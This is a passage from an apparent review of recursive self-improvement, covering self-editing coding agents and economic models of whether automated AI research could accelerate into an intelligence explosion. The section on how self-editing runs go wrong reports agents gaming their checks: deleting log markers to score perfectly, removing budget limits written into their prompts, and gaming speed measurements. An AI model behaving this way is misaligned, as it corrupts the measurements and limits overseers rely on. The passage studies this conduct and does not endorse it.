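No one has made this work for a realistic agent, because useful proofs are too hard to produce. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a tool that lets a coding agent run tests. Such a tool may help in the setup it was designed for but confuse the agent in another, and its effect depends on how the model was trained. No usable set of axioms describes how a large neural network will react to a new tool. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, show that even in principle, no general procedure can decide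 whether a rewrite is an improvement. Some rewrites may still be provable improvements, but a machine that requires proof will miss many good changes.

### Testing instead of proving

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, replaced the proof with a test score. They began with a short program, the improver, which asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one that scores highest. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. An improver's score is the average quality of the solutions it produces:

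*û*(*I*) = average over tasks of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

Here *I* is the improver, *s* is the starting solution to a task, *u* is the function that scores solutions, and *L* is the language model. Each round applies the current improver to itself to raise the score *û*, changing only the scaffold.

GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use established search methods such as genetic algorithms, and scores rose over the first few rounds on a puzzle that involves finding a hidden rule in noisy data. The new improver also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a standard logic problem called 3-SAT, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. The same procedure made performance worse with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so a self-editing loop needs a model whose edits help more often than they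 harm.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to a complete coding agent. Zhang and colleagues started with a simple agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a command line and a basic file editor. In each round, a separate model reads the log of a task the agent failed and proposes one new feature, which the agent adds to its own Python code. The new version attempts 10 coding tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. Every working version goes into an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak version can lead to a strong one.

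The program picks the next parent at random from the archive, with a weight of

σ(10(α − 0.5)) / (1 + *n*)

where α is the share of tasks an agent solves, *n* is the number of working offspring it already has, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the time-horizon formula. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once it has nine offspring, the two are about equally likely to be chosen. This stops the search from spending all its effort on the current leader.

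After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%, and with OpenAI's o3-mini the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The gains transferred less evenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the original's score on Polyglot, but the agent evolved on Polyglot reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

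The SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the money in such runs goes to testing, since a single evaluation on 60 tasks cost $350. Costs have fallen somewhat, and *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that comparable runs cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

Some of the improvement comes from using more inference compute. The evolved agent makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents generally cost more to run. In a control run, the original agent made all the edits. Performance improved at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that the self-edited agents had become better at editing. But the control run cost less than half as much, so spending may account for part of the difference.

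### Editing other programs, training data and weights

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve edits programs other than its own code. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the best programs become starting points for the next round. An earlier system, FunSearch, evolved short functions in this way. AlphaEvolve extended the method to whole files, according to *Infinity Machine* (2026), and mathematicians have applied it to 67 problems. The programs improve during a run, but the search procedure does not change. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) requires any claim of recursion to distinguish between improving the outputs and improving the search procedure. AlphaEvolve could still contribute to a slower loop of self-improvement, because it also works on algorithms and hardware designs that may help train later models.

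Self-adapting language models, or SEAL, change their own weights. The model writes "self-edits", which become its training data, and earns a reward if the retrained version does better on the task. A skill stored in the weights needs no extra instructions in the prompt, so it adds no computation to each answer. However, training on new material can damage skills the model already had. A developer can easily undo a scaffold edit, but has to retest a retrained model broadly to find out which skills it has lost.

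*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines these approaches. Its system, MetaRSI-v1, can edit its training data, scaffold and weights, and it chooses the order of these edits. The same model plays every role, so the gains can't come from a stronger teacher model.

### The strongest successors of 2026

Headline scores have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 53% for an early self-editing agent called SICA, 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for another system from 2026, all on parts of SWE-bench Verified. These systems ran on different models and, in some cases, different tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of whether self-editing itself has improved. It would be fairer to compare each system with its own starting point on the same model.

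*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) allows such a comparison on a recent model, GPT-6 Astra. In this system, a coding agent and an AI code reviewer evolve together, and a new reviewer replaces the old one only if it agrees better with a fixed set of known verdicts. On 28 held-out software tasks, the evolved coder solved 82.1% at low reasoning effort, compared with 75.0% for a coder evolved with a fixed evaluator, a difference of two tasks. The unmodified model solved 68.8% at low effort but 83.0% at high effort, so letting it think for longer achieved about as much as the evolutionary search. At high effort the evolved coder reached 85.7%, and its lead over the unmodified model shrank from about 13 points to less than 3.

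AIDE², from the company Weco AI, edits the code of an agent that does AI research tasks. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave every version the same budget for each task, so a higher score had to come from spending it better. The agent sees one set of scores while it works, and the system uses a hidden set to decide whether to keep its new code. In eight days the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which took two years to engineer, scored 0.749.

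One of the most useful changes was simply to use a short summary in place of the agent's entire history, which the original agent had put into most prompts. This made prompts about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks and left money for more attempts. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. Two repeat runs also made progress, but one accepted only two rewrites and the other only four.

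### Better at improving, or only better at the task

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reserves the term strong recursive self-improvement for systems that improve their ability to improve. A fixed optimiser that keeps producing better programs does not qualify. Its scores can rise without it becoming any better at improving itself. *Infinity Machine*, for example, describes a research agent that can rewrite its own scaffold, but all of the agent's discoveries so far have come from the unmodified version.

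To test for recursion, an assessor can take the original improver and the revised one, freeze both, and give them the same starting agent, the same budget and a task that neither has seen. The revised improver should produce the larger gain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, define a measure for this:

imp@*k* = test score of the best of *k* new agents − test score of the starting agent

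The researchers use separate validation tasks to choose the best agent, so that a lucky test result doesn't count. The comparison may still be uneven, because two improvers that generate the same number of agents can use very different amounts of computation, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *What Improves, Who Drives It*.

Three systems have undergone a test of this kind:

| System | What the test measured | Revised improver | Original improver |
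|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Gain in grading mathematics after 50 rounds | 0.630 | 0.0 |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Points gained in the second term | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Total points gained over five terms | 26.2 | 20.7 |
| AIDE² | Final score after 50 rounds | 0.780 | 0.782 |

The system in *Hyperagents* combines a task agent and an editing agent in one program, and can rewrite both. During runs on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, it gave itself a memory and a tool for tracking which edits had worked. The researchers then moved it to grading solutions to olympiad problems. Moving only the revised editing agent produced a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 from moving only the task agent.

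The revised improver's advantage over the original is smaller than the scores of 0.630 and 0.0 suggest. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format, which the original improver usually failed to do in 50 rounds. When the researchers let both improvers keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the two versions finished at 0.640 and 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The revised improver had a head start, but there is little sign that it could go further than the original. *Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

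MetaRSI-v1 provides evidence of a lasting advantage, but not of acceleration. Liu and colleagues report that the gains shrank from term to term with either improver. They also note that the totals leave out the resources used to revise the improver, and that counting these would reduce the net benefit.

The main eight-day run of AIDE² could not have shown recursion, because Weco's production agent proposed all the edits. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which one of the evolved agents proposed the edits instead. The evolved agent reached its final level in about 20 rounds, while the production agent needed about 40, but both ended at almost the same score. The researchers consider the result inconclusive because they did only three runs with each agent, and more would have been prohibitively expensive. Claims of recursion will become harder to check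 as self-editing systems become more expensive to test.

### How self-editing runs go wrong

Some systems raise their score by interfering with the measurement. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop an agent from falsely reporting that it had run a tool. Their checking program relied on special markers in the agent's logs. One version of the agent removed the markers and got a perfect score after two edits, without solving the problem. A version that didn't game the check scored 1.67 out of 2. Gaming was more common when the agent could see the checking code. A sudden perfect score is therefore a reason to read the edit that produced it, especially if the edit changes logs or tests. Zelikman and colleagues had a similar problem when later versions of their improver deleted the budget limits written into its prompt.

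Self-editing does not always make gaming worse. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, then checked whether the gains remained when the programs ran inside real training jobs. The original agent gamed the measurement in 55% of 38 cases and the final one in 32%, although nothing in the selection process rewarded honesty. The production agent did so in 39%, only three cases more than the final agent.

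Overfitting shows up as a larger gain on the tasks used for selection than on other tasks. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 points on its selection tasks but 16.5 on the full benchmark, nearly a third less. Part of that gap is luck, because with 50 tasks and a true success rate of 38%, chance alone moves a score about 7 points up or down, and choosing the best of dozens of agents favours those that scored well by chance. If a system keeps only its current best version, one lucky score can make it base all later edits on a worse version.

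*Organon* (2026) describes a plateau, a long run of attempts without a new record, on a programming contest problem. The first five candidates scored below the starting program, two of them after almost complete rewrites, so the agent began to require small edits. Two of the next six candidates set records, but the last 23 attempts set none. The agent attributed the plateau to the rule about small edits, which had prevented disastrous rewrites but probably also ruled out the larger change needed to set another record.

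Systems that train on their own output also risk model collapse, in which each generation of training data is less varied than the last. Fresh data or an outside check can limit this, but many subjects have no easy way to check results. Tan and colleagues counted 55 working self-improvement loops across 22 fields. All but two relied on automatic tests, simulations or reproducing a known result. None of the 33 loops added in August 2026 was in a field where checking requires laboratory work or expert judgment. Iacob and colleagues try to get around this with evolving AI judges, and their paper-writing agent raised its acceptance rate from 21.8% to 40.5%, though the reviewers on the panel that accepted the papers were also AIs.

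### Whether recursion requires self-knowledge

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang offer a more basic explanation for the plateaus, that current models can't represent themselves accurately. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's work in the 1940s on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. His design for a self-reproducing machine includes a complete description of the machine, which the machine both follows and copies.

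Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that self-improving AI has a similar threshold: to keep improving without outside help, a system must be able to simulate its own operation and use the result to decide what to change. They call this ability introspection. The requirement is not paradoxical, because a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can simulate themselves for a limited number of steps. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove the narrower result that any self-contained program that can deliberately turn itself into any other program must contain a full description of itself and a means of running that description.

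Today's agents are far from this. An agent can read its scaffold, but its weights are much too large to fit into its context, the text a model can take in at once. Evidence on models' self-knowledge is mixed. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did after being trained on records of that behaviour. Another study, of 21 models, found no such advantage.

The paper acknowledges that the threshold is a conjecture about a formal model and that crossing it would not guarantee any improvement in practice. It also discusses proposals for approximate self-descriptions, such as a file in which an agent records its abilities and typical failures. These might be enough for some purposes, but they could leave the agent unaware of whatever the description omits.

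Experiments with self-editing systems raise a stronger objection, which is that a system may not need to understand itself well to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved with a separate model diagnosing its failures, and AIDE² improved by having one model edit an agent that ran on another. Neither had to predict the effect of an edit, because it could try the edit and measure the result. Biological evolution has likewise produced more capable organisms without any of them understanding its own design. Better self-knowledge would make the search more efficient, since AIDE² spent resources on 92 proposals that it did not keep, but that does not mean a system must reach a certain level of self-knowledge before it can improve.

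The proof also covers only a self-contained program that can become any other program. The case that matters most for an intelligence explosion is broader, because an AI company can have its models help train a successor from scratch and test it from outside. If a system without an accurate self-description scored higher on imp@*k* in each of several generations, that would be strong evidence against the conjecture. No experiment so far has followed a system for long enough to test this.

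## AI doing AI research: when the feedback loop accelerates itself

The self-editing agents of 2026 mostly improved for a while and then stalled. A company whose AI systems carry out its research could get further, because it can train a better model as well as improve the scaffold, and that model can then work on its own successor. Better models add research effort, but research also uses up the easier ideas, so each further advance takes more effort. Progress accelerates if the added effort outweighs the growing difficulty, and economists have an equation for comparing the two.

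### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the speed of an intelligence explosion in one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that the equation is true by definition. The equation predicts something only once someone specifies how the two quantities change.

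Suppose that the system does all the work of improving itself, and that its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the added effort and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential.

Bostrom expects recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve) to stay level or drop when AI reaches human level, and effort to rise. At first the extra effort comes from people, because AI at that level attracts money and attention. Later the system passes what he calls the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. The guide's author finds this too vague to support a fast takeoff, since many projects attract more effort without coming to produce most of their own inputs. Google, for example,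 uses its own search engine, but the feedback is negligible. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, making search 10% faster saves 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes Bostrom's book as calling the equations "intended for illustration only". One of his example trajectories reaches infinity after 18 months, but it assumes constant recalcitrance. Bostrom adds that this assumption would stop holding near the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

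### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of technological progress that can do the job of Bostrom's ratio with quantities that people can try to measure:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology in Jones's work and usually algorithmic efficiency in models of AI research. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ is again the penalty for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

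The equation is easier to read as a percentage growth rate. Dividing both sides by *A* gives

growth rate of *A* = δ*L*^λ / *A*^β

This has the same form as Bostrom's ratio, research effort divided by difficulty. If λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate of efficiency falls to about 40% of its original value (10^−0.4) by the time efficiency has risen tenfold. To restore the original rate, the company would need about 4.6 times as many researchers (10^(0.4/0.6)).

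More generally, the growth rate of *A* stays constant when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. This happens when λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*, or

growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *L* = λ/β = *r*

*r* is the returns to research effort. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of research effort can support one and a half doublings of efficiency before progress slows. The formula can also be used to estimate *r* from history, by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew.

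In this model, the percentage rate of progress always falls if the number of researchers is fixed. According to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Jones attributed the long record of steady technological growth to a growing population. Better technology let the population grow exponentially, and more people produced more ideas. The same feedback loop could run much faster with AI, because a developer can add AI researchers without waiting for a new generation to grow up.

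### Replacing the researchers with AI

Suppose AI systems can do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the compute available to run them, *C*, multiplied by how efficiently they use it:

*L* = *CA*

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Substituting *CA* for *L* in Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ(*CA*)^λ *A*^(1−β) = δ*C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of compute is fixed, δ*C*^λ is just a constant, *k*, and the equation becomes

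d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, where *p* = 1 + λ − β

The number *p* is the growth exponent. Dividing by *A* again shows that efficiency grows at the rate *kA*^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, and the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that it continues with no additional people or chips. If λ is less than β, every gain lowers the growth rate. If they are equal, growth is exponential. The condition for acceleration can therefore be written equivalently as λ > β, *r* > 1 or *p* > 1.

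However, papers use the letter *r* for two different quantities. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, as above, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ = β, but they generally differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. A reader who mistook the 1.2 for λ/β, with the same β, would expect a much weaker acceleration.

The step *L* = *CA* is accurate if *A* measures inference efficiency, because halving the compute each researcher needs allows twice as many researchers. But most historical data are on training efficiency, and better training produces a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues treat the two alike by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains in capability, an assumption they describe as "potentially questionable". If a more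 capable model adds more to research than a proportional increase in copies would, the feedback loop is stronger than the equation implies.

### Two worked cases

The exponent determines whether progress speeds up, and the starting rate determines how soon. A convenient starting point is a threefold gain in efficiency each year, which is one of several estimates for the main stage of training that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list. As a continuous growth rate this is ln 3, or about 1.1 a year. Solving the equation from a starting rate *g*₀ gives the growth rate after *t* years:

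*g*(*t*) = *g*₀ / (1 − (*p* − 1)*g*₀*t*)

If *p* is greater than 1, the denominator reaches zero at *t* = 1/((*p* − 1)*g*₀), so the model has a finite-time singularity.

In the first case λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so *r* is 1.5 and *p* is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency raises the pace by about 15%, so the next takes about 87% as long. The first doubling takes 7.1 months, the second 6.2 and the third 5.4. Because the times keep shrinking by the same ratio, an infinite number of doublings would take only about 55 months in total, which puts the singularity at about 4.6 years.

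| Pace compared with the start | Time reached (years) | Efficiency compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.3 | 32 times |
| 10 times | 4.1 | 100,000 times |
| 100 times | 4.5 | 10 billion times |
| Infinite | 4.6 | Infinite |

Halfway to the singularity, the pace has only doubled, but it later rises from ten times the original to a hundred times in about five months. Efficiency rises 100,000-fold in the first 4.1 years, compared with about 90-fold if the pace had stayed constant.

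In the second case λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so *r* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.9. Each doubling now takes about 7% longer than the last, and the pace halves after about 9 years. AI does all the research in this case too, so full automation is not enough for an intelligence explosion, contrary to Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow. Efficiency still rises about a thousandfold by the time the pace halves.

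Both cases assume that progress initially continues at its old pace when AI takes over the research. But a company that replaced a few thousand researchers with millions of AI researchers would probably speed up at once. If the pace tripled on the first day, the singularity in the first case would arrive after 1.5 years instead of 4.6. In the second case, the pace would still decline, halving after about 3 years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which higher baseline productivity can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. A burst of progress just after automation is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. A pace that kept rising after the burst, with people and compute held constant, would be stronger evidence.

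### Whether λ can stay constant

For the pace to rise tenfold in the first case, AI research labour has to grow 100,000-fold, and the equation assumes that λ stays constant throughout that growth. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers that assumption implausible. Jones's equation implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, but no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of designing, building and testing, each of which depends on the last.

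Trammell proposes that research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the number of researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. A system for coordinating teams of agents is one example of such technology, and an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many designs at once is another. In the past, researchers were usually the scarcer of the two, so historical data reveal little about the other limit. There are three possibilities once AI researchers become abundant:

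- If the technology for working in parallel improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers, Jones's equation still applies.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

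In Trammell's model, an *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion from a fixed stock of inputs, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents begin to duplicate work. The 2026 team experiments, in which the best arrangement was often several small teams instead of one large one, are a start, but they used at most about a hundred agents per task, far fewer than in these models.

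### A loop as a chain of links

Jones's equation treats λ and β as constants, and *L* = *CA* makes research labour rise in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues drop both assumptions. They describe each step in the loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. In the Google example, making search 1% faster makes the staff about 0.005% more productive, so the elasticity is about 0.005.

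The main loop has two links. Higher algorithmic efficiency produces more capable AI, and more capable AI speeds up the discovery of further improvements. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links. For example, if a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%, the strength of the loop is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Efficiency also affects discovery directly, because past discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. Adding this direct effect gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

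direct effect + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → discovery) > 1

If the direct effect is 0.5, the numbers above give a total of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and progress slows in percentage terms. If the first link strengthens from 0.5 to 0.7, the total becomes 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.06, and progress accelerates. Because the links multiply, one very weak link can make the loop's contribution negligible, even if the other is strong. For example, if AI became vastly more capable but its extra capability did nothing for research, the loop would contribute zero.

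Jones's equation is a special case. Its direct effect is 1 − β. With *L* = *CA*, a 1% rise in efficiency adds 1% more labour, which speeds up discovery by λ%, and the total is 1 − β + λ, the growth exponent *p*. If a 1% rise in efficiency adds only *x*% to research effort, the condition becomes

*r* × *x* > 1

So an *r* of 1.5 is enough to keep the loop accelerating only if *x* is above about 0.67. If each 1% rise in efficiency adds only 0.6% to research effort, the product of *r* and *x* is 0.9 and the loop dies away. This matters before full automation, when human researchers still supply much of the effort and *x* may be well below 1.

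The links can also change as progress continues, so acceleration may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If both parts initially use the same amount of compute and AI cuts one part's use to a tenth, total compute falls by a factor of about 1.8. Even if that part needed no compute, the total would only halve. The loop looks strong at first and then weakens, a pattern they call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making inference faster, and less with designing new model architectures. In the 2026 tests, models likewise did better where a computer could check the answer.

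An acceleration might also be confined to AI research. The condition for acceleration involves only the capabilities that help find better algorithms. If those improve quickly while others are limited by a lack of data, progress in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the economy or in what AI systems can do outside research.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* replaces the sum of elasticities with a reproduction number, which works like *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor. The effects of an improvement compound from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and weaken if it is below 1. In this model, organisations that share improvements can be self-amplifying as a group even if none of them is alone. An assessor who measured the loop inside each company separately could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry. Feedback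 can also run between fields of research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors together, along with the revenue that funds further research, and find that growth becomes explosive if the combined loops overcome diminishing returns.

### Efficiency and the share of tasks AI can do

The models so far treat AI progress as a single quantity. Tadepalli, who objected that a crowd of first-year students could not replace Alec Radford, divides it into two. Efficiency is how much research a unit of inference compute can produce on tasks that AI can already do. Capability, in this model, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, α. Both improve as the technology level *A* rises:

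research labour supplied by AI ∝ *A*^η

share of tasks that only people can do = 1 − α = *A*^(−μ)

A larger η makes the AI workforce grow faster, and a larger μ makes the human-only share, 1 − α, shrink faster. Research effort has two upper limits, one for each parameter. The first is the combined labour of people and AI, which grows as *A*^η when AI labour dominates. The second comes from the remaining human tasks and is proportional to (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ is again the ease of substituting one task for another. Because 1 − α shrinks as *A*^(−μ), the second limit grows as *A*^(μ/(1−σ)).

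Each limit must rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which gives two conditions:

- **Efficiency:** λη > β
- **Capability:** λμ > (1 − σ)β

Progress keeps accelerating only if both are true. Over the long run, the slower of the two sets the pace.

Efficiency cannot replace capability because the tasks that still need people slow down everything else. If AI can write and test code but only people can decide which results to trust, a billion more copies of the AI will only lengthen the queue of results waiting for a decision. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As some tasks become cheap, those that have not improved take up a growing share of the total cost and eventually determine how fast total output can grow.

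The reason capability cannot replace efficiency is different. When an AI system learns to do more tasks, the developer has to spread the same compute over all of them. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for the equivalent of a million AI researchers. Even if AI learned to do nearly everything, total research effort could not exceed that of 1,001,000 researchers. Automation would give the company an enormous one-time gain. After that, its workforce would be fixed while new ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would slow as it does in Jones's model with a constant population.

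With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and η = 1, the efficiency condition is met, and *r* is 1.5, as in the first worked case. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, the capability condition requires μ to be above 0.26. This means every tenfold rise in *A* must cut the human-only share of tasks by at least 45%, for example from 50% to about 27%. If the share fell only to 32%, μ would be 0.2 and progress would eventually slow, despite the strong returns on efficiency.

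In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only humans can do approaches zero but never reaches it. Acceleration is still possible if that share shrinks fast enough, so it doesn't require full automation in this model. In the second worked case, full automation was not sufficient for acceleration. An assessor who waits for the last human task to disappear could miss the start of an explosion. How fast the human-only share is falling is a better sign, and people can observe it in advance.

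The only compute included is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments or training runs cannot slow research in the model. If both conditions are met, AI labour could replace human labour fast enough, but a company might still lack the chips to test all the resulting ideas.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In equations of the form d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation, and that accelerating growth does not always do this.

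Ord starts from any rule d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), where *f* gives the speed of progress at each level of *A*. Covering a small distance d*A* at speed *f*(*A*) takes a time d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

*t** = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

If the sum is finite, there is a singularity. In the first worked case, the sum is 5/ln 3, the same 4.6 years as before. If the sum is infinite, *A* may grow extraordinarily fast but is finite at every date. One example is the rule *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, which could apply if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose slowly, with the logarithm of their number, because they learned from one another.

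| Speed of progress | How *A* grows | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| *A*^0.9 (second worked case) | Like *t*^10 | No |
| *A* | Exponentially | No |
| *A* log *A* | As an exponential of an exponential | No |
| *A*^1.2 (first worked case) | Like 1/(*t** − *t*)^5 | Yes |
| *A*² | Like 1/(*t** − *t*) | Yes |
| *A*² added once per generation of fixed length | As an exponential of an exponential | No |

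In continuous equations, only a narrow range of rules gives accelerating growth without a singularity. The last row shows why such growth may still be the normal case. AI systems improve in steps, because a developer has to design, train and deploy each successor before it can contribute to research. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can be completed before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* is still finite on that date, however large the steps are.

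A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite. In an example Solomonoff gave in 1985, AIs take over the work of making faster computers, and their first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if successive generations took 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.

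Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and *A* grows without bound over the generations. The size of each step matters little. Even diminishing additions to *A*, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, can produce a singularity if the generation times shrink fast enough. Otherwise, even multiplying *A* by a larger factor each generation cannot produce one.

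The first worked case conflicts with this requirement well before its singularity. By the time the pace is ten times higher, efficiency doubles every 23 days, yet Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. One generation could bring several doublings at once, and improvements to a scaffold or an already trained model can arrive sooner. But the equation assumes that each gain speeds up research immediately. Once doublings come faster than new generations, the dates in the table are too early unless the generation time has also shrunk.

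Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He suggests that progress might instead start out exponential, at the speed of human research, then become faster than exponential as AI takes over and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth would be exponential again, now at machine speed, until it levels off as the technology approaches some limit. Growth could still be very fast in the middle stages. If each generation is 20% better than the last, two generations a year give an annual gain of 44%, while one a week gives a roughly 13,000-fold gain.

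This also makes an explosion harder to recognise from early data. If an index of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but there would be no singularity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of *f* or of the generation time, which can't be determined from measurements over a limited period. Ord suggests that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

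### What the models measure

Models built on *L* = *CA* describe an explosion in the efficiency of AI, and hence in the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run, but not in how intelligent each researcher is. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" and regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. But the bound is for systems that can already do AI research as well as people, and it does not show that a system with unlimited compute would be good at everything. Such a system might still be weak at tasks whose answers are hard to score, because current training depends heavily on scores.

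No one has yet built a comparable model of intelligence itself, partly because it has no agreed unit. The progress of chess programs, for example, has been roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. A claim that capability is growing faster than exponentially may therefore depend on the choice of scale. Switching to a logarithmic scale does not affect whether there is a singularity, however, because if a quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm reaches infinity on the same date.

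Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, the average time between its failures would become infinite, but its success rate would only rise to 100%. Ord argues that METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, at any length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

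Progress could also be worryingly fast without a singularity. Ord points out that if AI research ran ten times faster than human research, with no further acceleration, the world would see a decade of progress every year.

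## How strong the research feedback loop is today

By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. METR, which spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal records, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Yet one of the few public estimates of the feedback loop's strength is well below the level at which progress would keep accelerating by itself. These findings are compatible, because AI can write most of the code without making researchers much faster, and even a large speedup in their work need not start a self-sustaining acceleration.

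### What AI does inside the companies

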